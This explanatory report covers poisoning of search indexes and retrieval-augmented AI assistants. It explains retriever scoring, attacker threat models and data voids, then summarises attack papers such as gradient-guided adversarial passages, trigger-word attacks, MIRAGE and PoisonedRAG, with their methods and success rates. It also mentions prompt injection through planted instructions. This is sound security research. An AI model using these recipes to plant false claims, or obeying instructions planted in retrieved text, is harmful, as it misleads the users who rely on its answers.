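# Manipulating search and AI answers by publishing content for future queries

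## How retrieval works and what a publisher can do before the query arrives

Search engines and AI assistants answer questions from documents that other people publish. Anyone able to add a document to the collection they search can therefore try to influence an answer before anyone asks the question. *Retrieval Content Crafting*, an entry in the research organisation MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, defines the technique as writing content that user queries will retrieve and that will influence the user. In this report, such content is called a planted document, and the collection it enters is called the corpus.

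Site operators were manipulating search results before AI assistants existed. In the mid-1990s, they loaded pages with irrelevant words so that search engines would list them. A search engine returns a page of links for a person to choose from, whereas an assistant reads a handful of passages itself and composes a single answer, often for someone who never opens the source pages.

### From web page to answer

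Suppose a laboratory tests a jug water filter called the Kestrel and publishes a page honestly reporting that it removes chlorine well but lead poorly. Somebody else publishes a page claiming that the Kestrel removes lead. Months later, a buyer asks an AI assistant, "Does the Kestrel remove lead?"

A planted page must first get into the corpus. On the open web, this depends on a crawler, a program that follows links from known pages and downloads what it finds. Google Search works in three stages, crawling, indexing and serving, and Google warns that not every page gets through each one. During indexing, Google analyses the text, groups pages with similar content and picks one page to represent each group, so a hundred copies of the same claim may count for little more than one. AI answers on Google Search depend on the same index. Google tells website owners that its generative features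 fetch pages through its core ranking systems, and that a page can appear in those features only if Google has indexed it and can show it with a snippet.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, in which a language model answers from retrieved text, usually cut each document into chunks. OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval* gives a default chunk size of 800 tokens (words or pieces of words), with an overlap of 400. At these settings, a 2,000-token page becomes four overlapping chunks, and the system then ranks each chunk separately.

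Chunking can make honest pages harder to retrieve. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* gives the example of a chunk from a company filing that says revenue grew by 3% without naming the company or the quarter. A search for information about that company may miss the chunk. When Anthropic added 50 to 100 tokens of explanatory context to the start of each chunk, the share of relevant documents missing from the top 20 results fell from 5.7% to 3.7%. Someone writing a planted page can add such context by hand by repeating "Kestrel" and "lead" in every paragraph, while the laboratory's report may name the product only once, in its title.

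The retriever then scores the chunks against the query. The classic method counts words. Its standard form, BM25, adds up a term for each word of the query:

score = Σ (rarity of the word) × f(k + 1) / (f + k·L)

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, and k is a constant, commonly about 1.2. L is 1 for a text of average length and larger for longer ones. BM25 gives rare words more weight, so it finds an exact string such as "TS-999", the error code in Anthropic's example, where other methods may return pages about error codes in general. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. With k at 1.2 and a text of average length, one occurrence gives a factor of 1, ten give 1.96, and the factor stays below 2.2 however often the word is repeated.

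A dense retriever matches texts by meaning rather than by shared words. An embedding model turns each chunk, and later the query, into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. OpenAI illustrates the difference with the question of when we went to the moon. A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the question but scores 65% on vector similarity, while a sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% on shared words and 28% on vector similarity.

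Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show how a planted page wins. In this example, the first number represents how much a text is about the Kestrel in general, the second represents how much it is about lead, and every vector is scaled to length one. Similarity is then the product of the first numbers plus the product of the second. The buyer's question is (0.6, 0.8). The laboratory's chunk, which covers flow rate, price and chlorine before it gets to lead, is (0.96, 0.28), so its similarity to the question is 0.80. The planted chunk is (0.8, 0.6), which gives it a higher similarity of 0.96.

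| Query | Laboratory's chunk | Planted chunk |
|---|---|---|
| "Does the Kestrel remove lead?" (0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| "Is the Kestrel any good?" (1, 0) | 0.96 | 0.80 |

This arithmetic doesn't measure truth. The planted chunk scores higher than the laboratory's text on the question about lead because more of it is about lead, and it scores lower on the general question for the same reason. A writer who expects both questions can write a chunk that falls between them. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, derive the general rule that an adversary with a sample of expected queries should maximise similarity to their average. The average of the two queries above is (0.8, 0.4), and a chunk pointing in that direction scores about 0.89 on each. It still scores higher than the laboratory's text on the lead question, and it still scores lower on the general question, but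 by a smaller margin.

The retriever passes on only the k highest-scoring chunks, called the top-k. Many systems combine keyword and vector scoring, then apply a reranker, a slower model that processes the query together with each candidate and reorders the candidates. Anthropic's set-up retrieved 150 candidates and kept 20 after reranking. OpenAI's file search tool rewrites the question, splits complex ones into several searches, runs keyword and vector search, reranks the results, and by default puts at most 20 chunks into the model's input. A planted chunk that scores well on only one kind of search may therefore not reach the model.

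Keyword scoring is still used. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) reports a test of it inside a research agent, a system in which the language model runs its own searches. BM25, a keyword scoring method, combined with GPT-5.5 found over 94% of the relevant documents, while two baselines with dense retrievers found roughly 79% and 81%. The stronger model and the deeper result lists may explain part of that gap, but a writer still cannot assume that the target system ignores exact words.

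With agents, the retriever may also receive different queries from the one the user typed. A simple pipeline searches the index once with a fixed query. In agentic search, as *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) describes it, the model determines what to search for, how often, and whether the results are sufficient. Google's AI features do something similar, called query fan-out. A question about a lawn full of weeds may trigger searches for the best herbicides, weed removal without chemicals, and weed prevention.

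Finally, the system combines its standing instructions, the remaining chunks and the user's question into one input, and the model writes an answer. The answer may still not use the planted chunk. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) separates four outcomes: the answer repeats the content without a link, repeats it with a link, includes only the link, or includes neither. Studies that count citations therefore measure something different from studies that count false claims.

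### The expected effect of a planted document

The adversary has to fix the text before knowing the query. What the text can achieve is an average over all the queries that may come:

expected effect = Σ over queries q of P(q) × R(q) × G(q)

P(q) is the probability of query q, R(q) is the chance that the system retrieves the document for that query, and G(q) is the chance that the document, once retrieved, changes the answer in the intended way. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) states the same objective as an expectation over a distribution of queries that the attacker cannot observe. Researchers call R(q) and G(q) the retrieval condition and the generation condition, terms associated with PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants false answers to known questions.

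Suppose 20 of every 100 questions about the Kestrel are about lead, and the planted page reaches the model for 90% of them and changes half of the resulting answers. That is 9 changed answers (20 × 0.9 × 0.5). The other 80 questions are general. If the page reaches the model for a quarter of them and changes a tenth of those answers, that adds 2 more (80 × 0.25 × 0.1), so the page changes 11 answers in 100. A laboratory test of the lead question alone would have measured a success rate of 45%.

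Most attack papers choose the target questions and then measure R × G on them. Their reported success rates leave out P(q), which determines whether anyone outside the laboratory encounters the attack, so an attack can have a 95% success rate on a question that nobody asks.

Because the factors multiply, the attempt fails if any one of them is zero. For text written without regard to retrieval, the zero is usually the middle factor, the chance of being retrieved. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues put malicious text that they had not optimised into 11 standard test collections and ran natural queries against them. The retriever never returned the malicious text because legitimate documents were always closer to the query.

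Query rewriting complicates the sum, which now runs over searches that the system issues and the user never sees. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that a single poisoned page is hard to get retrieved when the attacker does not know the queries and the agent rewrites them. It also cites work in which well-designed poisoned documents were still retrieved reliably, and it does not count rewriting as a dependable defence. These findings can both be true, because rewriting hurts a page that matches one sentence word for word but gives a page that covers a whole topic several chances to be retrieved instead of one.

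### What the adversary knows about the query

An attack is easiest when the attacker knows the exact question. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), the attacker has a list of questions, each paired with a wrong answer, and adds one document per question. Several earlier attacks copy the expected question into the planted text. Assuming that the attacker knows the wording is fair for a question that thousands of people phrase almost alike, but for most other questions it overstates what the attacker is likely to know. Ben-Tov and Sharif label this setting "Knows All" and call it simplistic.

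A more realistic assumption is that the attacker knows the topic of future queries. Someone spreading a falsehood about a politician, for example, wants to reach people who ask about that politician, however they word the question. Ben-Tov and Sharif call this setting "Knows What" and assume the attacker has a small sample of queries on the topic, possibly generated by the attacker. *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (2026) assumes less knowledge. Its attacker knows an article's topic, its audience and what those readers are likely to want, and tries to make a brand more visible by adding a single sentence about it to the article. GEO stands for generative engine optimization, the tuning of web content for AI answers.

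In another family of attacks, the attacker plants a document that the retriever returns only when the query contains a secret trigger word. Chen and colleagues object that somebody must get that word into the user's query, which is rarely feasible in an open setting.

An attacker may also have only a broad sample of queries, on topics from finance to art, and hope that one text will be retrieved for unseen questions of every sort. Ben-Tov and Sharif call this setting "Knows (Almost) Nothing". They found the attack possible but hard, and it took far more planted passages than targeting a single concept. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a way to need fewer passages, in which the attacker sorts the sampled queries into clusters and optimises a small set of texts to target them.

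Chen and colleagues claim that their method requires no knowledge of users' queries. It extracts the factual claims from a legitimate document and has a language model write questions about them in the voices of six kinds of searcher, from a novice to an analyst. It then works some of those questions into a falsified version of the document. The researchers test the result on real user questions that were not used to construct it. The attacker still knows the subject in advance, because the test questions concern facts in the document the attacker chose to falsify, but has no record of what people ask.

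The remaining possibility is to create the query. An adversary coins a term, publishes pages that use it, and then gets the term in front of people, who look it up. The adversary knows the exact wording because they wrote it. This also answers the objection that trigger words require someone to tamper with the query, because people will type the word themselves if they have a reason to.

### Write access, knowledge of the system, and goals

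A threat model is the list of assumptions about what an attacker knows, can do and wants, and it covers write access as well as knowledge of queries. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, treats insert-only access as the realistic case, where the attacker can add documents but can't read or delete the rest. How hard it is to add a document depends on the corpus. For a company's internal assistant, it may take a break-in or just an email that the system indexes with the rest. On the web, it may take only a free account. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) models a publisher who can register on public platforms, post through the normal interface and use AI systems only as an ordinary user. The study also models a more capable publisher who may break the platforms' terms but still needs no inside access.

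Editing an existing page can be better than publishing a new one because the existing page is already indexed. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), the attacker finds forum threads and similar pages that recur across many searches on a topic, and adds a short passage to them. The attacker then needs to predict which pages will be retrieved, which is easier than predicting the question.

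Much of the literature assumes that the publisher's content gets into the corpus. *ToxicRAG* assumes write access and leaves open whether any real deployment would grant it. *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* analyzes only cases where the altered article is already in the corpus. Such results show what happens after content has been crawled and indexed, but they don't estimate how often crawling and indexing succeed.

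Researchers call an attacker's knowledge of the target system white-box if the attacker can inspect the model's parameters, black-box if not, and grey-box if it is a mix of the two. White-box access can be easy to get because, as Ben-Tov and Sharif point out, many products use open-source retrievers, which anyone can download and study. One small public embedding model had passed 300 million downloads by February 2025.

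Papers use "black-box" loosely, and the access they give the attacker can differ considerably. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* uses it for an attacker who can query the retriever and see which documents come back, but can't see the embeddings. Chang and colleagues let the attacker buy embeddings from the same commercial service as the target, from $0.21 per targeted query. Chen and colleagues allow neither kind of access, so their attacker develops the attack on substitute models. *ToxicRAG* calls its setting black-box but not knowledge-free, because the attacker still has the questions.

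Goals differ too. Promotion raises the visibility of a product or a name and need not involve a false statement. Misleading requires the system to adopt a particular wrong answer or, in attacks on opinion, to lean towards one side of a dispute. Suppression exploits the limit on k: if a system passes on five chunks and five planted ones outrank the laboratory's report, the report is left out even though no one has altered it. Blocking aims to prevent any answer. Chen and colleagues mention a denial-of-service attack that plants documents written to make the system fail on chosen questions. An "attack success rate" may refer to any of these goals, so two such rates are comparable only when the goals match.

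### Neighbouring practices

Ordinary search engine optimization (SEO) also means writing for future queries, as when a plumber puts the town's name on the front page of a website. Google encourages site owners to make pages that crawlers can reach and readers find useful, and says the same advice applies to its AI answers. Planting a document involves almost all the same techniques, but ordinary SEO differs in that the text would serve the person who asked. Google's policy forbids making separate pages for every variation of a query when the main aim is to manipulate rankings or AI responses.

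Search spam is the abusive form of SEO. Spammers traditionally want people to visit a page that carries advertising or sells something. They fail if the page ranks first but gets no clicks, whereas a planted document can succeed without any visits if the assistant repeats its claim. Where AI answers draw on a search index, a spam page that ranks well also becomes a candidate for the model's input.

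Training-data poisoning contaminates the text a model learns from, and the effect stays in the model's parameters until someone retrains it. Corpus poisoning, as Ben-Tov and Sharif stress, involves no retraining. It can work as soon as the index includes the document, and it stops when the document leaves the index. One web page can serve both attacks, since crawlers collect pages for both search and training. "LLM grooming", the usual name for flooding the web with propaganda meant for language models, covers both routes, and someone who sees only a chatbot's answer may be unable to tell which one produced it.

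Indirect prompt injection plants instructions instead of claims. The hidden text might be an instruction to an email assistant to forward a password, and the attack succeeds if the model follows it. A planted document in the narrower sense only makes a claim, such as that the Kestrel removes lead, and relies on the model to treat that claim as evidence. A filter that looks for commands will miss it. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* entry allows for both kinds of content in the same document, and both have the same retrieval problem to solve. Chang and colleagues build their injected text from a short trigger fragment that gets the text retrieved and an attack fragment that carries the payload. The trigger fragment would serve the same purpose if the payload were a false claim.

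### Data voids

R(q) depends on the competition as much as on the planted text. Text planted for "Is coffee bad for you?" competes with thousands of pages, while text planted for the name of a hamlet competes with almost none. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" for queries with so little competition. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines one as a search term for which the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Its example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people, for which Bing and Google mostly returned automatically generated pages from weather, directory and property services. Golebiewski and boyd argue that a new website with a little optimization would reach the front page of results.

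Hardly anyone searches for Harrold-Oklaunion, so a page that dominates the results for it reaches almost no one. In the formula, R is close to one and P is close to zero. A void becomes useful to a manipulator when something raises P. The five types of void that Golebiewski and boyd describe in the 2019 edition of their report differ largely in what raises it.

Breaking news suddenly increases searches for obscure terms. In November 2017, after a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, people who had never heard of the town looked it up. Manipulators used Twitter and Reddit to link the town and the gunman's name with "Antifa", the label for militant anti-fascist groups. Golebiewski and boyd report that the manipulators influenced the first page of results and the search engines' automatic suggestions within hours, and that a Newsweek headline about the false claim then spread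 it further. This type of data void, a gap in reliable search results, closes when proper reporting arrives, so manipulators have little time to work.

Strategic new terms are the coined queries described earlier. Members of conspiracy forums invented "crisis actors" for the survivors and parents of the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting. The Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe (2019), summarising the report, notes that the phrase broke into national news six years later, after another shooting. By then, pages about it were already online. In *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that the people behind such terms were building a whole ecology around the words, rather than trying to send everyone to a single website as a new brand would. This is more of a problem than a single website for an assistant that compares several sources, because the sources will agree.

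Outdated terms open a void slowly, as writers stop using a phrase that people still search for. A search engine that favours fresh pages will then promote whoever still publishes on it. Fragmented concepts are sets of terms deliberately kept apart so that people who use one side's words for an issue find only that side's pages. Problematic queries are search terms that have long returned bad results and will keep doing so until someone publishes better material. The 2018 edition cites "black on white crime", the phrase that Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, said he had typed into Google before he reached a white supremacist site. That edition had only three types, one of which involved no manipulator, as when image searches for "CEO" returned rows of white men because of who held the job and what stock-photo agencies sold.

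Golebiewski and boyd were writing about lists of links, where a person could at least see that the results looked thin. A chatbot's answer may give no such sign. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes a claim, circulated by Russian state media, that a January 2025 strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih had killed a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen. The Danish military told NewsGuard, the news-rating company where Sadeghi works, that it had no such instructor. Before the story, the name had belonged online to an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to America, so anyone who searched for it afterwards was likely to find the people who had made up the instructor. Several chatbots, including Meta's, repeated the death as fact. Sadeghi gives no rate for this particular claim, so the case doesn't show how common the failure was.

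## Passages built to be retrieved by questions nobody has asked yet

A planted page ranks high in a data void because it has almost no competition. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) at Princeton and Tsinghua universities tested a harder case, in which the planted text competes with millions of ordinary passages and the attacker has not seen the questions. Earlier attacks had altered passages to rank for one known query or a handful. The researchers used a computer search to generate short passages, added them to large public test collections, and then ran questions that had not been used to generate the passages. They counted the attack on a question as successful if the retriever returned at least one of their passages in its top 20 results.

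### Searching for the passage

The attacker needs a copy of the retriever and a sample of questions like the ones users will ask. Zhong and colleagues took their samples from the training portions of Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia, and MS MARCO, a set of web search queries. They then looked for the passage a with the highest average similarity to the sample Q:

average similarity = (1 / |Q|) × Σ over q in Q of E(q) · E(a)

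E turns a text into its vector, and the dot is the similarity calculation from the Kestrel example.

A 50-token passage drawn from a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens has 30,000^50 possible versions, too many to try. The researchers instead improved one passage step by step, using a method adapted from HotFlip, a 2018 technique for altering text so that a classifier mislabels it. The program starts with a random passage from the corpus. At each of 5,000 steps, it picks one of the passage's tokens at random and computes the gradient, which is the direction in which moving that token's vector would raise the average similarity fastest. Multiplying the gradient by the vector of every token in the vocabulary gives a quick estimate of each replacement's effect. The estimate is rough because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the vector, and replacing a token makes a much larger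 one. The program therefore measures the actual similarity for the 100 most promising tokens and keeps the best. This is a white-box attack because computing the gradient requires the model's parameters.

One passage can't suit every question, so the researchers used the standard k-means algorithm to sort the sample questions into groups with similar vectors, then ran the search once per group. For a group of questions about basketball, the search produced a passage that included the words "bulls" (a team) and "russell" (a player).

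### Results on unseen questions

The table shows the share of unseen Natural Questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20, in a corpus of 2.7 million passages.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
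| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| ColBERT, with 250-token passages | 0.1% | 8.5% | 20.1% |

Contriever's developers trained the basic version without labelled pairs of questions and passages, and a single planted passage appeared in its results for most questions. The other retrievers learned from labelled pairs, and one passage had almost no effect on them. ColBERT stores a vector for every token instead of one for the whole text, so changing a single token matters less. When Zhong and colleagues planted 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, at least one appeared in the results for at least half of the test questions on all five single-vector retrievers.

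The researchers also moved 50 passages optimised on Natural Questions into collections on other subjects, with Contriever as the retriever. The passages reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions in a financial collection, 97.2% in a collection from the question site Quora, and 76.1% in a task of finding related scientific papers.

The similarity between the test questions and the sample questions explains only part of this success. The researchers tested this by inserting, for each test question, only the passage optimised for the nearest group of questions. Success fell from 94.1% to 74.0% on the financial questions and from 76.1% to 28.6% on the scientific papers, so many of the scientific queries had been returning a passage optimised for a less similar group.

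### Why one passage can lie close to many questions

A thousand questions can be treated as a single target, the average of their vectors, because a passage's dot product with that average equals the average of its dot products with each question's vector.

That target works better the more similar the questions are to one another. Suppose every question vector has length one and the average similarity between two questions is c. The average of many such vectors then has a length of about √c, and a passage vector of length one pointing in the same direction has an average similarity of about √c to the questions. If c is 0.49, that similarity is about 0.7, so the passage is closer to the questions than they typically are to one another. Ordinary passages seldom point in that direction because each is about a specific subject. Grouping the questions first raises c within each group, which is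 why ten passages do so much better than one.

Retrievers tend to give texts on the same topic similar embeddings. For *Someone Hid It!* (2026), Li, Cao and colleagues had a language model write ten texts on each of 24 topics. In one retriever, the chemical engineering texts had similarities of 0.67 to 0.90 with each other and at most 0.58 with texts on other topics. The paper aims to hide documents rather than get them retrieved. Adding ten tokens, chosen without knowing the query or the retriever, cut the share of relevant documents in the top 25 from 35.8% to 28.5% on one retriever but had almost no effect on another.

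A planted passage near the middle of the questions must still outscore the genuine passages for each one, and a good answer can lie very close to its question. Against Contriever, the search got around this by finding passages with longer vectors. Contriever doesn't scale its vectors to length one, so a passage's score is its similarity in direction multiplied by the length of its vector. In the Kestrel example, a chunk aimed at the average of the two questions scored 0.89 on each. The laboratory's page scored 0.80 on the lead question and 0.96 on the general one, so the chunk beat it only on lead. If the chunk's vector had a length of 1.2, it would score 1.07 on each question and beat the page on both.

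Zhong and colleagues found that their Contriever passages did have unusually long vectors. When they capped the length of every passage vector at 1.75, the success rate dropped from 99.4% to 0.6%, and when they ignored length it dropped to zero. They ran this test on passages optimised for the uncapped score, so an attacker who knew about the cap might do better. The researchers tested transfer to other subjects only on Contriever, where a very long vector scores well on questions about almost anything. The 94% result on financial questions may therefore reflect Contriever's scoring rule more than dense retrieval in general.

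Keyword search has no comparable midpoint where one passage can match many different questions. When the researchers optimised a passage for BM25, a keyword-ranking method, they got the word "what" repeated 50 times, and the retriever returned it for none of the test questions. BM25 gives the least weight to most of the words that varied questions share, and repeating them soon stops raising the score.

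### What gibberish costs the attacker

The passages are unreadable because the objective doesn't reward grammar or sense. The program keeps any token that raises the similarity, even if it doesn't fit the words around it, and very few sequences of 50 tokens are sentences. The result is a string of loosely related keywords and word fragments.

Such a passage is good enough for an attacker who only wants to push useful results off the list, but it is nearly useless for spreading a message, because it tells a reader nothing and contains no claim for a language model to repeat. In the formula for expected effect, the search has raised R, the chance of retrieval, but left G, the chance of changing the answer, near zero. Software that scores how natural a text is can also easily detect such passages.

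Zhong and colleagues tried to add a message by starting each passage with a fixed sentence of conspiracy theory about chemtrails and letting the program change only the rest. This reduced the success rate against Contriever from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage, and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten. The researchers take the ten-passage result to mean that a user would see the sentence after two or three questions. But a user who sees a line of propaganda followed by gibberish may not believe it, and the experiment did not test how a reader or a model would interpret it.

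### Doing without the questions

The method still needs sample questions. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses the corpus instead. A program sorts the documents into clusters, takes the one nearest the centre of each cluster, and generates a nonsense text with nearly the same vector. The attack assumes that a central document is retrieved for many queries.

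To make the twin, a small neural network alters the document's vectors. The network is trained to keep the vectors close to the originals while changing the words. A second model, which the researchers trained to recover text from vectors, then turns the altered vectors back into tokens. Changing the vectors directly is faster than swapping one word at a time and avoids the rough estimates that swapping involves. A document takes about two minutes, while the fastest gradient-guided program takes roughly four times as long. The researchers estimate that the original program takes more than two hours per passage, so 500 passages would take more than a thousand hours on one graphics processor.

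Success rates were broadly comparable with those of gradient-guided replacement, and the text had much lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. In the Natural Questions test, perplexity was about 230 instead of 8,000. The text was still deliberate nonsense, because the researchers regard the attack as successful when a user opens a top result and finds it worthless. Their main success measure is also looser than a place in the top 20, because the planted document has to outrank only the lowest-ranked relevant document, which is easier when a query has many relevant documents.

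### Readable text and trigger words

An attacker who wants a passage to be believed must select for readability while generating it. *Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2024) uses a language model to write the text one token at a time by proposing likely continuations. At each step, the program keeps the 30 partial texts that score best on both similarity to the sample questions and readability, as rated by a language model. It only compares scores, so it needs no gradients. The attacker needs access to embeddings from the target's retriever, but not to its parameters.

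Zhang and colleagues took 20 documents from a collection of misinformation and had GPT-4o write 20 questions about the topic of each. They used ten of the questions to find a short, readable addition to the document and the other ten to test it. On Contriever, the addition raised the share of test questions that returned the document in the top five from 4.5% to 33.5%. On a newer retriever, GTE-Qwen, the share rose from 16.5% to 43.0%. These rates are much lower than those for gibberish on Contriever, but here the document carries a complete false story. The results are probably inflated because GPT-4o wrote both sets of questions, so the test questions resemble the others more than real users' questions would. This experiment measured only retrieval and didn't check whether a model went on to repeat the misinformation.

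Some attacks require the attacker to anticipate only one word of the question. Phantom and BadRAG, both from 2024, plant a document meant to be retrieved for any question that contains a chosen trigger word. According to Zhang and colleagues, both need white-box access to the retriever. Phantom uses HotFlip and produces unnatural text. BadRAG optimises the document for retrieval, while a person writes the part meant to influence the model's answer.

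An attacker doesn't need to tamper with the query if the trigger is a word people already type, such as a company's name. Zhang and colleagues chose ten triggers that occur in real MS MARCO queries, gathered the training queries containing each one, and planted a few readable documents per trigger. For unseen queries containing a trigger, Contriever returned a planted document in the top five 46.0% of the time, and GTE-Qwen did so 23.5% of the time. Once the document was in the input, a small Llama model produced the attacker's hostile sentence in 76% of cases. However, the planted text contained an explicit instruction to write that sentence, so the result demonstrates prompt injection and doesn't show that the model would have accepted a false claim as evidence.

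### Simulated users

MIRAGE, the method by Chen and colleagues that invents questions in the voices of six kinds of searcher, produces readable text without access to the target system. It works some of the invented questions into the falsified document, then improves the document in rounds. A substitute retriever scores how close each draft is to the invented questions. A substitute language model answers a question when given both the true document and the draft, and a judge decides whether the answer adopted the false claim. The program then compares the best draft with the worst, writes out why one did better, and revises accordingly.

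Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each of three collections, planting one document per trial. The target system retrieved documents with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and wrote answers with GPT-4o mini. When the aim was to change a single fact, the planted document ranked in the top five for 75.7% of questions on biomedical papers, 99.7% on financial reports and 100% on news events. The model adopted the false claim at rates of 78%, 96% and 75%. The researchers leave this second rate undefined for planted documents that were never retrieved, so it appears to cover only the questions where retrieval succeeded. If so, multiplying the two rates gives about 59, 96 and 75 changed answers per 100 questions.

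The effect shrinks when one planted document falsifies many facts from its source and the questions can be about any of them. In a second experiment that tested this, the same multiplication gives 19, 17 and 16 changed answers per 100.

This experiment also measured how much unnatural text weakens an attack. As a baseline, Chen and colleagues adapted a method from Zhong and colleagues. In the many-fact test on the biomedical papers, the retriever returned the baseline's documents more often than MIRAGE's, 48.9% against 40.2%. But the model adopted the false claim in only 15% of those cases, against 47% for MIRAGE, so the baseline changed about 7% of answers and MIRAGE about 19%. Rewarding MIRAGE for misleading the model also slightly reduced retrieval. In the single-fact test on the same papers, the retriever returned MIRAGE's documents for 80.3% of questions before the researchers added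 that reward and 75.7% afterwards.

The invented questions seem to be a fair substitute for real ones, at least when the real ones are only reworded. When another model paraphrased the users' questions, the retrieval rate fell only from 75.7% to 74.3%. But the planted document in these trials began as a rewrite of one already in the corpus, which gave it an advantage.

### How newer retrievers hold up

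Most of the retrievers that Zhong and colleagues attacked are small models from around 2020. The leading retrievers are now adapted from large language models like those that power chatbots. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) used gradient-guided token replacement to attack six of these and two older designs, again optimizing the passages on sample questions and testing them on unseen ones. The table shows how often a planted passage reached the top 20 when the researchers added 50. HotpotQA is a set of questions whose answers require facts from more than one Wikipedia page.

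| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO (older design) | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 (older design) | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE, 7 billion parameters | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

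Contriever is the only one of the eight retrievers whose score depends on vector length, and it is again by far the most vulnerable. The attack also worked on some of the other seven, which compare only direction, so vector length doesn't fully explain the vulnerability. The newer retrievers resist better as a group, but a model's type doesn't reliably predict how well it will resist. The attack's success rate against Linq was under 1% on MS MARCO but 44% on HotpotQA. ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed are all specialised for questions that need reasoning, but only ReasonIR resisted well. In the Qwen3 family, the success rate on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% for the smallest model to 11.0% for the largest. Li and colleagues could not explain why GTE had a perfect record, partly because GTE's developers have not published the details of its training.

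They describe the white-box setting as an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve, but that holds only if the search finds the best possible passages. Zhong and colleagues reached 34.9% of MS MARCO questions with 50 passages against the fine-tuned Contriever. Three years later, Li and colleagues reached 89.3% with the same model and number of passages, using an improved version of the search. A zero for GTE may therefore mean that no such passage exists, or that this program can't find one.

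Gibberish also works only on the retriever it was made for. Li and colleagues tried passages built for each retriever on all the others, and success stayed below 1% in every pairing. Zhong and colleagues had found the same in 2023, even between the two versions of Contriever. An attacker who doesn't know which retriever the target uses will therefore rarely succeed with this method. However, Li and colleagues did not test the stronger approach of first training a substitute to imitate the target.

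Readable text on a single subject seems to transfer between retrievers better than gibberish does. Qwen3's largest model returned gibberish for about 5% of Natural Questions when the corpus held 50 planted passages, but it returned a single MIRAGE document for 76% to 100% of questions about one fact, even though the attackers had optimised that document on a different retriever, BGE-M3. The tests used different questions and corpora, but a difference in this direction is to be expected. Developers train retrievers to place clear paragraphs by subject, so a paragraph on interest rates gets a largely similar placement from one retriever to another, while the placement of a string of random fragments varies. Readability alone doesn't guarantee transfer, since Zhang and colleagues report that their readable texts transfer poorly between retrievers. Those texts ranked highly because of a short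 addition tuned to one model's embeddings, whereas a MIRAGE document is about the subject of the question throughout.

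## PoisonedRAG: false answers written for a known question

An attacker who knows the exact question needs neither sample queries nor a copy of the retriever. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) got language models to give chosen false answers to chosen questions by adding five short texts per question to collections of millions of texts. Later papers on attacking RAG systems often use the method as a baseline, and several have found that its success depends heavily on the conditions of the original test.

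### Two conditions and a two-part text

The attacker picks a question Q, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and a false answer R, such as "Tim Cook". The attacker can add texts to the corpus but can't read what it already contains, and has no access to the language model that will write the answer. The attacker has the retriever's parameters in the white-box version but can't even query it in the black-box version.

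A planted text P has to meet two conditions:

retrieval condition: P is among the top k texts for Q

generation condition: LLM(Q, P) = R

The generation condition is that the model answers R when P is the only text it receives. A real system gives the model P along with other texts, which the attacker can't see. Zou and colleagues reason that a text that works alone is more likely to work alongside others, but it may still fail.

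The two conditions can conflict, because the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. The researchers therefore build P from two parts, S for retrieval and I for generation. They make I first. They give GPT-4 the question and the false answer, and ask for a text of about 30 words that would lead a model to that answer. They then test I on a model and ask GPT-4 for another text if the model doesn't give the false answer. This took between one and three requests per text on average.

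In the black-box version, S is an exact copy of the question. The attacker doesn't need to know which retriever the target uses, because any retriever should score a text that opens with the question as very similar to the question. In the white-box version, S starts as the question, and HotFlip, the token-replacement technique described earlier, changes it to raise the whole text's similarity to the question. That takes about 26 seconds per text, while copying the question takes almost no time.

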